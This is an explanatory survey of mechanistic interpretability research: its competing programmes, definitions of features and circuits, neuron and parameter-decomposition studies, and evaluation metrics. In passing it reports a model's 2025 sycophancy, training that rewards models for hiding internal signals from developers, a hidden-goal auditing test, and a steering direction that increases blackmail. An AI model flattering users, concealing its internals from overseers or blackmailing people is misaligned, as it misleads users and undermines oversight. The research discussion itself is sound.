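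As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent work with the GPT-2 circuit for picking out names, published in 2022, which contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did so in small models trained from scratch to have few connections, which Gao admits makes the comparison harder. Gao also accepts that the approach can't scale to the most advanced models, but hopes that understanding a model the size of the original GPT-1 would show researchers how to tackle the next size up.

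Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues more generally that there is reason for hope, because biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, and interpretability researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

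One reader of Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, even in principle, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't help, since being certain of any single answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The reader asked how ambitious research would differ from pragmatic work if the researcher settled for a well-supported answer rather than certainty.

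Another reader answered that the two kinds of work have different limits. Developers who train or select models using a signal from inside them also reward models that hide the signal. Understanding where the signal comes from might let developers correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone can get it in time.

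Readers of the DeepMind post argued about whether researchers can plan for important discoveries. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all on a ten-year deadline. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both claims could be true, and neither settles how many researchers should do each kind of work, which is what the stated disagreement is mostly about. Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants the next researcher to choose pragmatic work, while Gao objects to writing that goal off. Nanda has sometimes gone further. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

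### Six research orientations

The pragmatic and ambitious programmes are two of six "orientations" that Barez and colleagues distinguish. Each has its own measure of success.

| Orientation | Aim | How researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety without full understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | Give a complete causal account of a model | Faithfulness, and whether the explanation allows someone to predict activations |
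| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form in training | Whether signs of a transition coincide with the formation of a mechanism |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour by way of training | Accuracy of forecasts, effects of interventions |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and mechanisms |
| Automated | Analyse models at a scale that people can't manage | Coverage, robustness and faithfulness |

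Developmental researchers and researchers working "across time" both study training, but for different purposes. A developmental researcher might track the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's effective complexity, to detect when the model's internal organisation changes. A researcher working across time would want to predict before training ends whether a model will become dangerous, and to prevent that, for instance by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

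The field is less divided than the table makes it look. Introspective and automated work are largely ways of obtaining explanations, and pragmatic and ambitious researchers could use either. A model's account of itself can be fluent but wrong, so researchers have to compare it with evidence from other methods. The introspective orientation therefore can't have a standard of success independent of the other orientations.

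Researchers still disagree about when they have done enough. Ambitious researchers hold that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, while pragmatic researchers hold that it can already make systems safer. Barez and colleagues think no orientation is best for every purpose, and they describe how to divide resources among the orientations as an open, non-technical problem.

### Answers to the sceptics

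People outside the field often question whether any of these programmes is worthwhile. Potts (2025) answers six such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some skeptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists face a harder task without despairing. Others say that AI is engineering and can manage without analysis. Potts compares this to telling structural engineers to do without models of wind.

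A third group defines interpretability as analysis only, which excludes improving models. Potts considers this definition too narrow. In response to the complaint that interpretability hasn't led to improvements, Potts lists counterexamples, starting with Zeiler and Fergus, who used their visualisations to design a better image classifier. Some sceptics cite the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple systems trained at a larger scale beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts answers that analysis can reveal how to scale, as when researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order and found schemes that work for much longer texts.

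Potts largely agrees with the sceptics on the last doubt, that interpretability isn't helping with AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing to assess a model's risks today, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

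Potts is inconsistent about what counts as interpretability. When defending the field's record of improvements, Potts includes "free-form, ad hoc analyses". But Potts also says people found the causes of the sycophancy through free-form analysis, and doesn't count that as a success for interpretability. Including such analysis in both cases would mean that interpretability did help with safety here, while excluding it would shorten the list of improvements.

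The Sonnet 4.5 result came about a month later. Google DeepMind classes it as a use of model internals, not as interpretability, because the researchers used the activations to control the model rather than to understand it. Under that classification, it isn't the success story that Potts lacked. Potts recommends that interpretability researchers "diversify away from AI safety", citing the field's value for linguistics and cognitive science. A researcher who took that advice would find DeepMind's criterion for choosing problems of little use.

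### Would the groups accept the same answers?

Researchers who expect different answers are more likely to agree on how to test generalisation than on how to test any other question on the lists. If a claim about one model fails on slightly different inputs, they will all trust it less, whatever they wanted to use it for.

Researchers share completeness as a goal, but they disagree about what counts as progress towards it. Gao would count a circuit that passed a stricter test as progress, even in a tiny model. Google DeepMind wants researchers to judge ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks, not by approximation error. It also asks for an especially convincing justification for projects on models as small as GPT-2.

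They disagree about usefulness in much the same way. Martian wants interpretability tools to beat simple alternatives on practical tasks, "with no exceptions". A method that lost such a comparison this year would have failed by that standard, but Gao could reasonably reply that it was never meant to be useful so soon. Both sides could be right about the experiment, since they disagree about its purpose.

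Researchers partly agree on using predictions as a test. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction of what an intervention will do as a proxy task, which is close to what Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020. Its only condition is that the prediction shouldn't be stated purely in the field's own terms. For example, "This feature represents awareness of testing" is weaker evidence than "adding this direction makes the model blackmail people more often".

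In another promising test, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. The researchers know the right answer, and finding it seems to require the sort of understanding that both groups want. In the best-known version, however, the teams also received data that included some of the suspicious documents used in training. A team could find the goal by searching those documents, without learning how the model worked.

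## Do researchers mean the same thing by feature, circuit and mechanism?

Most open problems researchers list concern features, circuits or mechanisms, but researchers use each term in several senses. Two people who define a feature differently can report different numbers of features in the same network without either making a mistake.

"Feature" can refer to something in the world or to something in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate the two. The content of a representation is what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its vehicle is the part of the network that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Counting contents may give a different number of features than counting vehicles.

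### Counting the features of a small network

Imagine a network that represents the day of the week with just two numbers. It places the seven days at equal distances around a circle. If Monday is day 0, the activations for day k are

h_k = (cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Researchers have found similar circles in real language models. Suppose two later parts of the network use these numbers. One does calendar arithmetic, finding the day three days after Monday by rotating Monday's point three-sevenths of the way round the circle. The other responds only to Saturday and Sunday.

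How many features does this network have?

| Definition of a feature | Count | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|---|
| A property that people recognise and can read from the activations | 8 or more | The seven days, "weekend" and so on |
| A direction, using as few as possible | 2 | The two axes |
| An entry in a seven-entry sparse dictionary | 7 | One entry for each day |
| A structure of any number of dimensions | 1 | The circle |
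| A property that activates a mechanism | 2 | Position in the week, and "weekend" |

A sparse autoencoder would use seven entries rather than two because it is trained to keep few of them active. With one entry per day, any input needs only one active entry, whereas with one entry per axis, six of the seven days need both.

The definition of "feature" affects whether the superposition hypothesis is true of this network, because seven features in two dimensions would be in superposition and two would not.

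The linear representation hypothesis also comes in two forms, a strong one that covers every concept and a weak one that covers only some. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activations are a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear calculation can recover each feature from the activations.

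If each day is a feature, the circle satisfies the first condition but not the second. The obvious detector for Monday measures how far the activations point in Monday's direction. It gives 1 on Monday, but also 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday. A cut-off at 0.8 would separate Monday from the other days, but a cut-off is a nonlinear step.

This affects how many features a network can store. Garg and colleagues cite a classical result that the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k) when only k of m possible features are present at once and the decoding may be nonlinear. For 10 features out of a million, that expression is about 115, so superposition could let a network use far fewer neurons than one per feature.

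### Definitions that refer back to the network

Tan complained that definitions of "feature" tend to be circular. Even a careful definition by Barez and colleagues shows the problem. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify in different contexts.

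For a familiar concept such as "Texas", a researcher can label texts about Texas and compare the labels with the network's activations. But Barez and colleagues also allow concepts that are specific to machines and have no natural human description. Nobody can label texts for such a concept in advance, so the researcher has to identify it from the activations. A feature for such a concept is a structure in the network that corresponds to a unit of information in the same network. The causal requirement excludes patterns that have no effect on behaviour, but it doesn't determine where one feature ends and the next begins.

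Researchers could avoid the circularity by counting only concepts that people recognise, but they would then miss anything people have no words for. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out that work on sparse dictionaries often relies on a version of this restriction by tacitly assuming that each entry has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. It is unclear what counts as a single meaning, since "weekend", for example, could be one or two.

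Defining a feature as a property that activates a mechanism also avoids the circle, but only if researchers can define and find mechanisms independently.

### Evidence against simple directions

Circles show that some features need more than one dimension. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that most mechanistic work could accommodate this with little change. They thought it mattered more that features behave linearly. The model should represent two features together by adding their directions, and a more intense feature by a larger multiple of its direction. They wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if this turned out to be false.

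Multidimensional features may be common. Goodfire reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional. Its method is designed to find such features, because it divides activations into subspaces, but Goodfire also says that these features explain the activations better.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, steered common language models and found that a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, depending on how strongly Hewitt added it. Adding more of this direction therefore didn't mean adding more of the same feature. In a second experiment, two directions each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

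Hewitt optimised the directions to have these effects, so a critic could say that they are artificial and that the model never uses them. Hewitt replies that directions from sparse autoencoders, or from averaging activations, are no more natural, and that optimised ones steer better. The objection still has some force, because the experiments show how a model responds to directions that someone has searched for, and Hewitt accepts that other directions may be truly linear. But the result undermines the common practice of calling a direction a feature because it steers the model towards a behaviour, since by that test Hewitt's first direction would be four features.

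Feature splitting is one of two anomalies on Sharkey's list that also make features hard to count. A broad entry in one dictionary splits into narrower entries in a larger one, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

The other is feature absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over from a broad one. It is a side effect of training for sparsity. Suppose a text about Houston should activate two entries:

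h ≈ φ_Texas + φ_Houston

The autoencoder can instead learn one entry equal to the sum of the two. It then needs only one active entry to reconstruct the same activations, and its training rewards using fewer. Anyone who used the separate "Texas" entry to find every text in which the model represents Texas would miss texts about Houston.

### The return to neurons

Researchers took up sparse dictionaries because of polysemantic neurons, and Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In 2026 several groups challenged this view.

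These neurons are in the part of each transformer layer that transforms the information at each position. Each neuron computes one number from the model's running total, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the total. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits from neuron to neuron.

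Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in October that its best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the feature wherever it had room. Cammarata's paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing anything there.

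Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last-layer neurons had almost all seemed to represent arbitrary mixtures of concepts. With newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons represented broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. One neuron might cover many kinds of car.

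Cammarata estimated how many jobs each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has, counting its positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise as neurons extend what they originally detected, step by step, during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

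The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it varies with how many weak activations the researcher includes and whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Smith raised the same difficulty about dictionary entries.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the claim more testable. It defined a neuron's roles by its connections with other neurons, and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. In another Qwen model, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated ones.

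Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, with 95% accuracy. But the passages were compared with random text, which is easier to tell apart than passages on related subjects. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair.

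*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated meanings if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

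Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These results are consistent with the old observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but they suggest that labelling neurons from their inputs alone made them look more confusing than they are.

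Others doubt that readable neurons make a large model easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because larger models have more neurons, the largest Gemma still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone trying to explain its answers would have to read far more of them.

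The choice of texts could also matter, because a neuron's description may be accurate for ordinary text and fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the Goodfire work but noted that people took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

Neurons have had mixed results in practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

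Together, these findings make it hard to argue that neurons can't be used as a basic unit. They don't refute superposition in language models, because a network with readable neurons could still represent additional features as combinations of neurons.

### Circuits and mechanisms

Researchers use "circuit" in two main ways, according to Barez and colleagues. Some look for the smallest set of attention heads and layers that reproduces a model's performance on a whole dataset, such as a thousand questions about state capitals. Others trace how features lead to the answer on one input, for instance from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The first kind of circuit might contain nothing that corresponds to Texas, and the second might not apply to any other question.

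Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a description of a mechanism, which they define broadly as any organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Neither definition specifies how to divide a network into mechanisms.

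### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition uses a stricter definition. A network's weights do the computing and, unlike its activations, stay fixed after training. The method tries to divide the weights into parts that the network uses separately.

Weights come in large tables, or matrices. The first step is to write each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + Δ

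Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the outgoing activations. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

Next, the method estimates which pieces the network needs for a given input. It tests the estimate by running the network with altered weights:

W′ = (the needed pieces) + r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + …

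Here the second part covers only the pieces that are supposedly unneeded, and each r is a number between 0 and 1. If those pieces really are unneeded, the output should stay the same whatever the values of r. Training adjusts the pieces until they have four properties:

- They add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- The needed pieces give the right output in combination with any selection of the others.
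- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third property is the most recent addition. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), researchers using the earliest version kept only the most important pieces, removed the others together, and trained the pieces they kept to match the original output. This can go wrong if two pieces have large but opposite effects. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unneeded, although removing either alone would change it. Later researchers therefore removed pieces in random combinations.

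*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random combinations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. It applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as the units from activation-based methods, and they gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training.

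They also showed less feature splitting, which the third property should help to prevent. If the method split one Texas mechanism into a Houston copy and a Dallas copy, each would carry only part of the effect, because the copies have to add up to the original weights. The network would then need both copies on a text about Houston, so the method couldn't count the Dallas copy as unneeded.

Unlike the neurons in the 2026 studies, the pieces also cover attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a piece often spans several attention heads. In one case, two pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited some weights by hand and produced the change they intended in how the model predicts emotions. This is good evidence that they had understood that part of the model.

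Goodfire, where both Cammarata and Bushnaq work, has published arguments for two different basic units in the same year. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in April that neurons don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. Their own method has so far worked on a much smaller model than Qwen3-32B, which has nearly 500 times as many parameters. The method also assumes, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) states, that a network's mechanisms combine by simple addition in its weights. That was approximately true of the networks in that paper but may not be true of every network.

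*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls any set of components with the required properties the network's mechanisms. This makes the word precise, but also makes the existence of mechanisms partly a matter of definition. Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously call such components strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, and add that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

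### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. A biologist can study an ecosystem, an organ or a cell, and none of these levels is the only real one. They think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a particular purpose. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a network has a single true set of features.

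Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour and argue that this explanation is unique. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give the causal steps, and could turn out to be false. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the model's outputs, but their stronger sense of faithfulness also requires it to match the model's activations at each layer.

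This test improves on comparing outputs because it would expose an explanation that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. But it can't determine how many features the calendar network has. The two axes and the seven day directions reconstruct exactly the same activations, so both descriptions would pass, and choosing between them requires another criterion.

Even under pluralism, some decompositions are faulty. Splitting may be harmless, since a researcher could reasonably use "weekend" for one purpose and "Saturday" and "Sunday" for another. But absorption is a fault for any purpose that relies on the label, because a "Texas" entry that stays inactive on texts about Houston leads to false predictions.

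## What do interpretability researchers measure?

Researchers can measure how well a description of a network works without first settling what a feature is. Most of their measurements start from the same experiment, in which they replace some of the network's activations and see how much its performance changes. Barez and colleagues call the change the intervention effect:

s(S, x) = M(x) − M(x, with S replaced)

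S is the set of components under study, such as one feature, a few neurons or a whole circuit. M is the model's performance on input x, for instance the probability it assigns to the right answer. In the invented Dallas example, ablating the "Texas" feature lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.8 to 0.3, so the intervention effect was 0.5. Averaging this effect over many inputs gives the effect on a behaviour.

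Barez and colleagues sort the field's measures into five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether a method attributes a behaviour to the right components, and completeness is how much of the behaviour those components account for. Stability is whether a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter. Causal validity is whether the components cause the behaviour, and human interpretability is whether people can understand and use the explanation.

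### Attribution faithfulness

Measuring every intervention effect directly is slow, because each one needs its own run of the model. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Many researchers therefore use estimates, such as edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation.

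Effect agreement measures whether such estimates can be trusted. If a(S, x) is the importance that a method assigns to the components S on input x, then

effect agreement = correlation between a(S, x) and s(S, x) across inputs

A correlation ignores scale. If a method estimates effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 where the measured effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its effect agreement is 1, even though every estimate is double the measured effect. Barez and colleagues therefore add the effect-size error, the average absolute difference |a − s| between estimated and measured effects, which is 0.2 here.

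Some estimates miss an effect altogether. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effects implied by a probe with the effects of ablating single autoencoder features (setting them to zero). In 213 of 548 cases where ablation had a non-negligible effect, the probe implied none, because it read only the final word position and the feature was never active there.

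Counterfactual recovery measures how far patching S from a run on input x₂ into a run on input x₁ moves the result towards x₂:

recovery = [M(x₁, with S from x₂) − M(x₁)] / [M(x₂) − M(x₁)]

Suppose M is the probability of "Springfield", which is 0.05 on the Dallas prompt and 0.85 on the Chicago prompt. If patching the supposed state feature raises M on the Dallas prompt to 0.65, recovery is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 0.75.

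This score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because the patched run can move the wrong way or overshoot the target. A small denominator magnifies either result. Wu and Barez give examples from a closely related score, which compares a circuit's performance with the full model's on a question and on a corrupted version of it. Performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

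| | Full model | Full model, corrupted question | Circuit | Score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Second question | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, corrupting the input hardly changed the model's performance, so a modest difference between circuit and model became a score above 2. On the second, the model did fairly well even on the corrupted question, and the circuit did much worse than that. The bounded score is Wu and Barez's alternative:

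1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

A bounded score treats overshooting and undershooting alike, and any circuit that misses by more than the whole gap scores 0. Bounding makes averages over many questions more stable but discards information. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit that, when isolated, preferred the wrong answer to the right one. Its signed score was −0.35, but its bounded score would have been 0. Researchers can avoid losing this information by publishing the signed scores alongside the average bounded score.

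### Completeness

Loss recovered is the usual measure of how much a sparse autoencoder preserves. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: once normally, once with the activations at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and once with those activations ablated. Then

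loss recovered = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 11.0, the score is

(3.3 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.96

But replacing the activations with their average over many texts might raise the loss only to 5.0. The same reconstruction then scores

(3.3 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = 0.85

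The autoencoder raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases. The score changes because it expresses that increase as a share of 8.0 in the first case and of 2.0 in the second, so two laboratories could publish 0.96 and 0.85 for identical autoencoders.

Comparing an autoencoder with zero ablation overstates the autoencoder's quality, because zero ablation harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Gao and colleagues preferred the second figure, which is easier to interpret but requires knowing how performance grows with computing power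 in that family of models. Zero ablation is still common, and both *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use it.

Unexplained variance compares the activations themselves:

unexplained variance = average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean

Barez and colleagues define unexplained variance as the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, one that always outputs the mean activation scores 1, and a worse one scores more than 1. Most researchers report explained variance, which is 1 minus this number. However, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines "explained variance" as the error divided by the variance, so a reconstruction whose error is 10% of the variance would score 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9.

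Loss recovered and explained variance mean little without L0, the average number of features active on an input. In the days-of-the-week network, for example, the seven-entry dictionary and the two axes both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the dictionary has an L0 of 1 and the axes have an L0 of about 1.9. However, an autoencoder with unlimited entries could give every possible activation its own entry, which would reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, and advises researchers to compare autoencoders at several levels of sparsity.

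An average can also hide the inputs that an explanation doesn't cover. Barez and colleagues propose measuring behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which the intervention effect reaches some minimum size. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, using the well-known GPT-2 circuit for picking the right name in a sentence. By the usual average, the circuit recovered 0.956 of the model's performance. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that the model got wrong.

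This didn't show up in the average partly because the model rarely errs on the task. It made 225 mistakes on one test set of 26,000 prompts. But the gap also appeared on harder tasks. On science questions that a Gemma model often got wrong, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another circuit for picking names scored 1.486, meaning it preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. It fails as an explanation of the full model because it leaves out whatever makes that model less certain, and it reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues got the original circuit to reproduce many more of the errors by adding 63 combinations of attention head and word position that it had omitted. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct answers.

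### Stability

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. To measure cross-seed agreement, a researcher trains K autoencoders that differ only in their seeds and averages the similarity of their features over all pairs:

cross-seed agreement = [1 / K(K−1)] × sum of Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features from seed i. The formula doesn't specify how to compute Align. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine with its match was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction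 the autoencoder uses to write it back.

By this test, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a small model, shared 42% of their features. Larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Autoencoders trained with an older method shared more, so the instability comes partly from the autoencoder's design.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, computed a score for each feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, chose one, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features:

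reappearance rate = number of other autoencoders with a match / 95

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often.

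The unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they weren't just noise. For example, two runs might use different pairs of axes to describe the plane containing the circle of weekdays. Cross-seed agreement would then be low even though both runs had found the same structure.

The 0.75 can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. A good score on completeness also doesn't imply stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on less data can match a reference autoencoder on several performance measures without reproducing its features.

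Barez and colleagues also propose measures for two other kinds of change. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the gap between the best and worst results under reasonable settings, divided by the average result. Paraphrase consistency asks whether an intervention has the same effect when someone rewords the input:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s across paraphrases / average of s² across paraphrases)

Consistency is 1 if the effect is 0.5 on every wording, and 0 if the effect is 0.5 on half of the wordings and −0.5 on the other half.

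### Causal validity

Three scores ask whether the chosen components cause the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything except S ablated / normal performance

specificity = |effect of S on the target behaviour| / sum of |effect of S| on the target and control behaviours

In the Dallas example, necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. If the model still gave "Austin" a probability of 0.6 with everything outside the circuit ablated, sufficiency would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If ablating the circuit also changed performance by 0.1 on each of two control tasks, such as naming rivers and adding numbers, specificity would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

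A mechanism can be necessary or sufficient without being both. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the answer, each may be sufficient without being necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Each score also needs a comparison. On a task with two possible answers, a circuit that does nothing will be right about half the time, so a sufficiency of 0.5 may be due to chance. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's score with those of random sets of components of the same size. Specificity depends on which behaviours are used as controls, since adding ones that the intervention disturbs will lower it.

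Researchers also use "specificity" in other senses. In *MechRL* (2026), a circuit is specific if random circuits of the same size don't reproduce the behaviour. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) measures specificity by dividing the intended effect of ablating features by the unintended effects. For 500 features, this ratio was 21.8 with the paper's new type of autoencoder and 1.4 with a standard one. The intended effects were similar, but ablating the standard autoencoder's features had much larger unintended effects.

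Circuit researchers usually call sufficiency, or something close to it, "faithfulness". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven studies and found that no two had used the same procedure to measure it. The study that discovered the GPT-2 circuit for names ablated whole components and reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%.

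The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. The original study averaged the performance of the circuit and of the model over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 0.85, whereas averaging the two ratios gives 2.9, because the ratio on the second prompt is 5. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extremes as artefacts of small denominators, which is a good reason to divide the averages. But dividing the averages hides real variation between prompts, so the spread is worth reporting as well.

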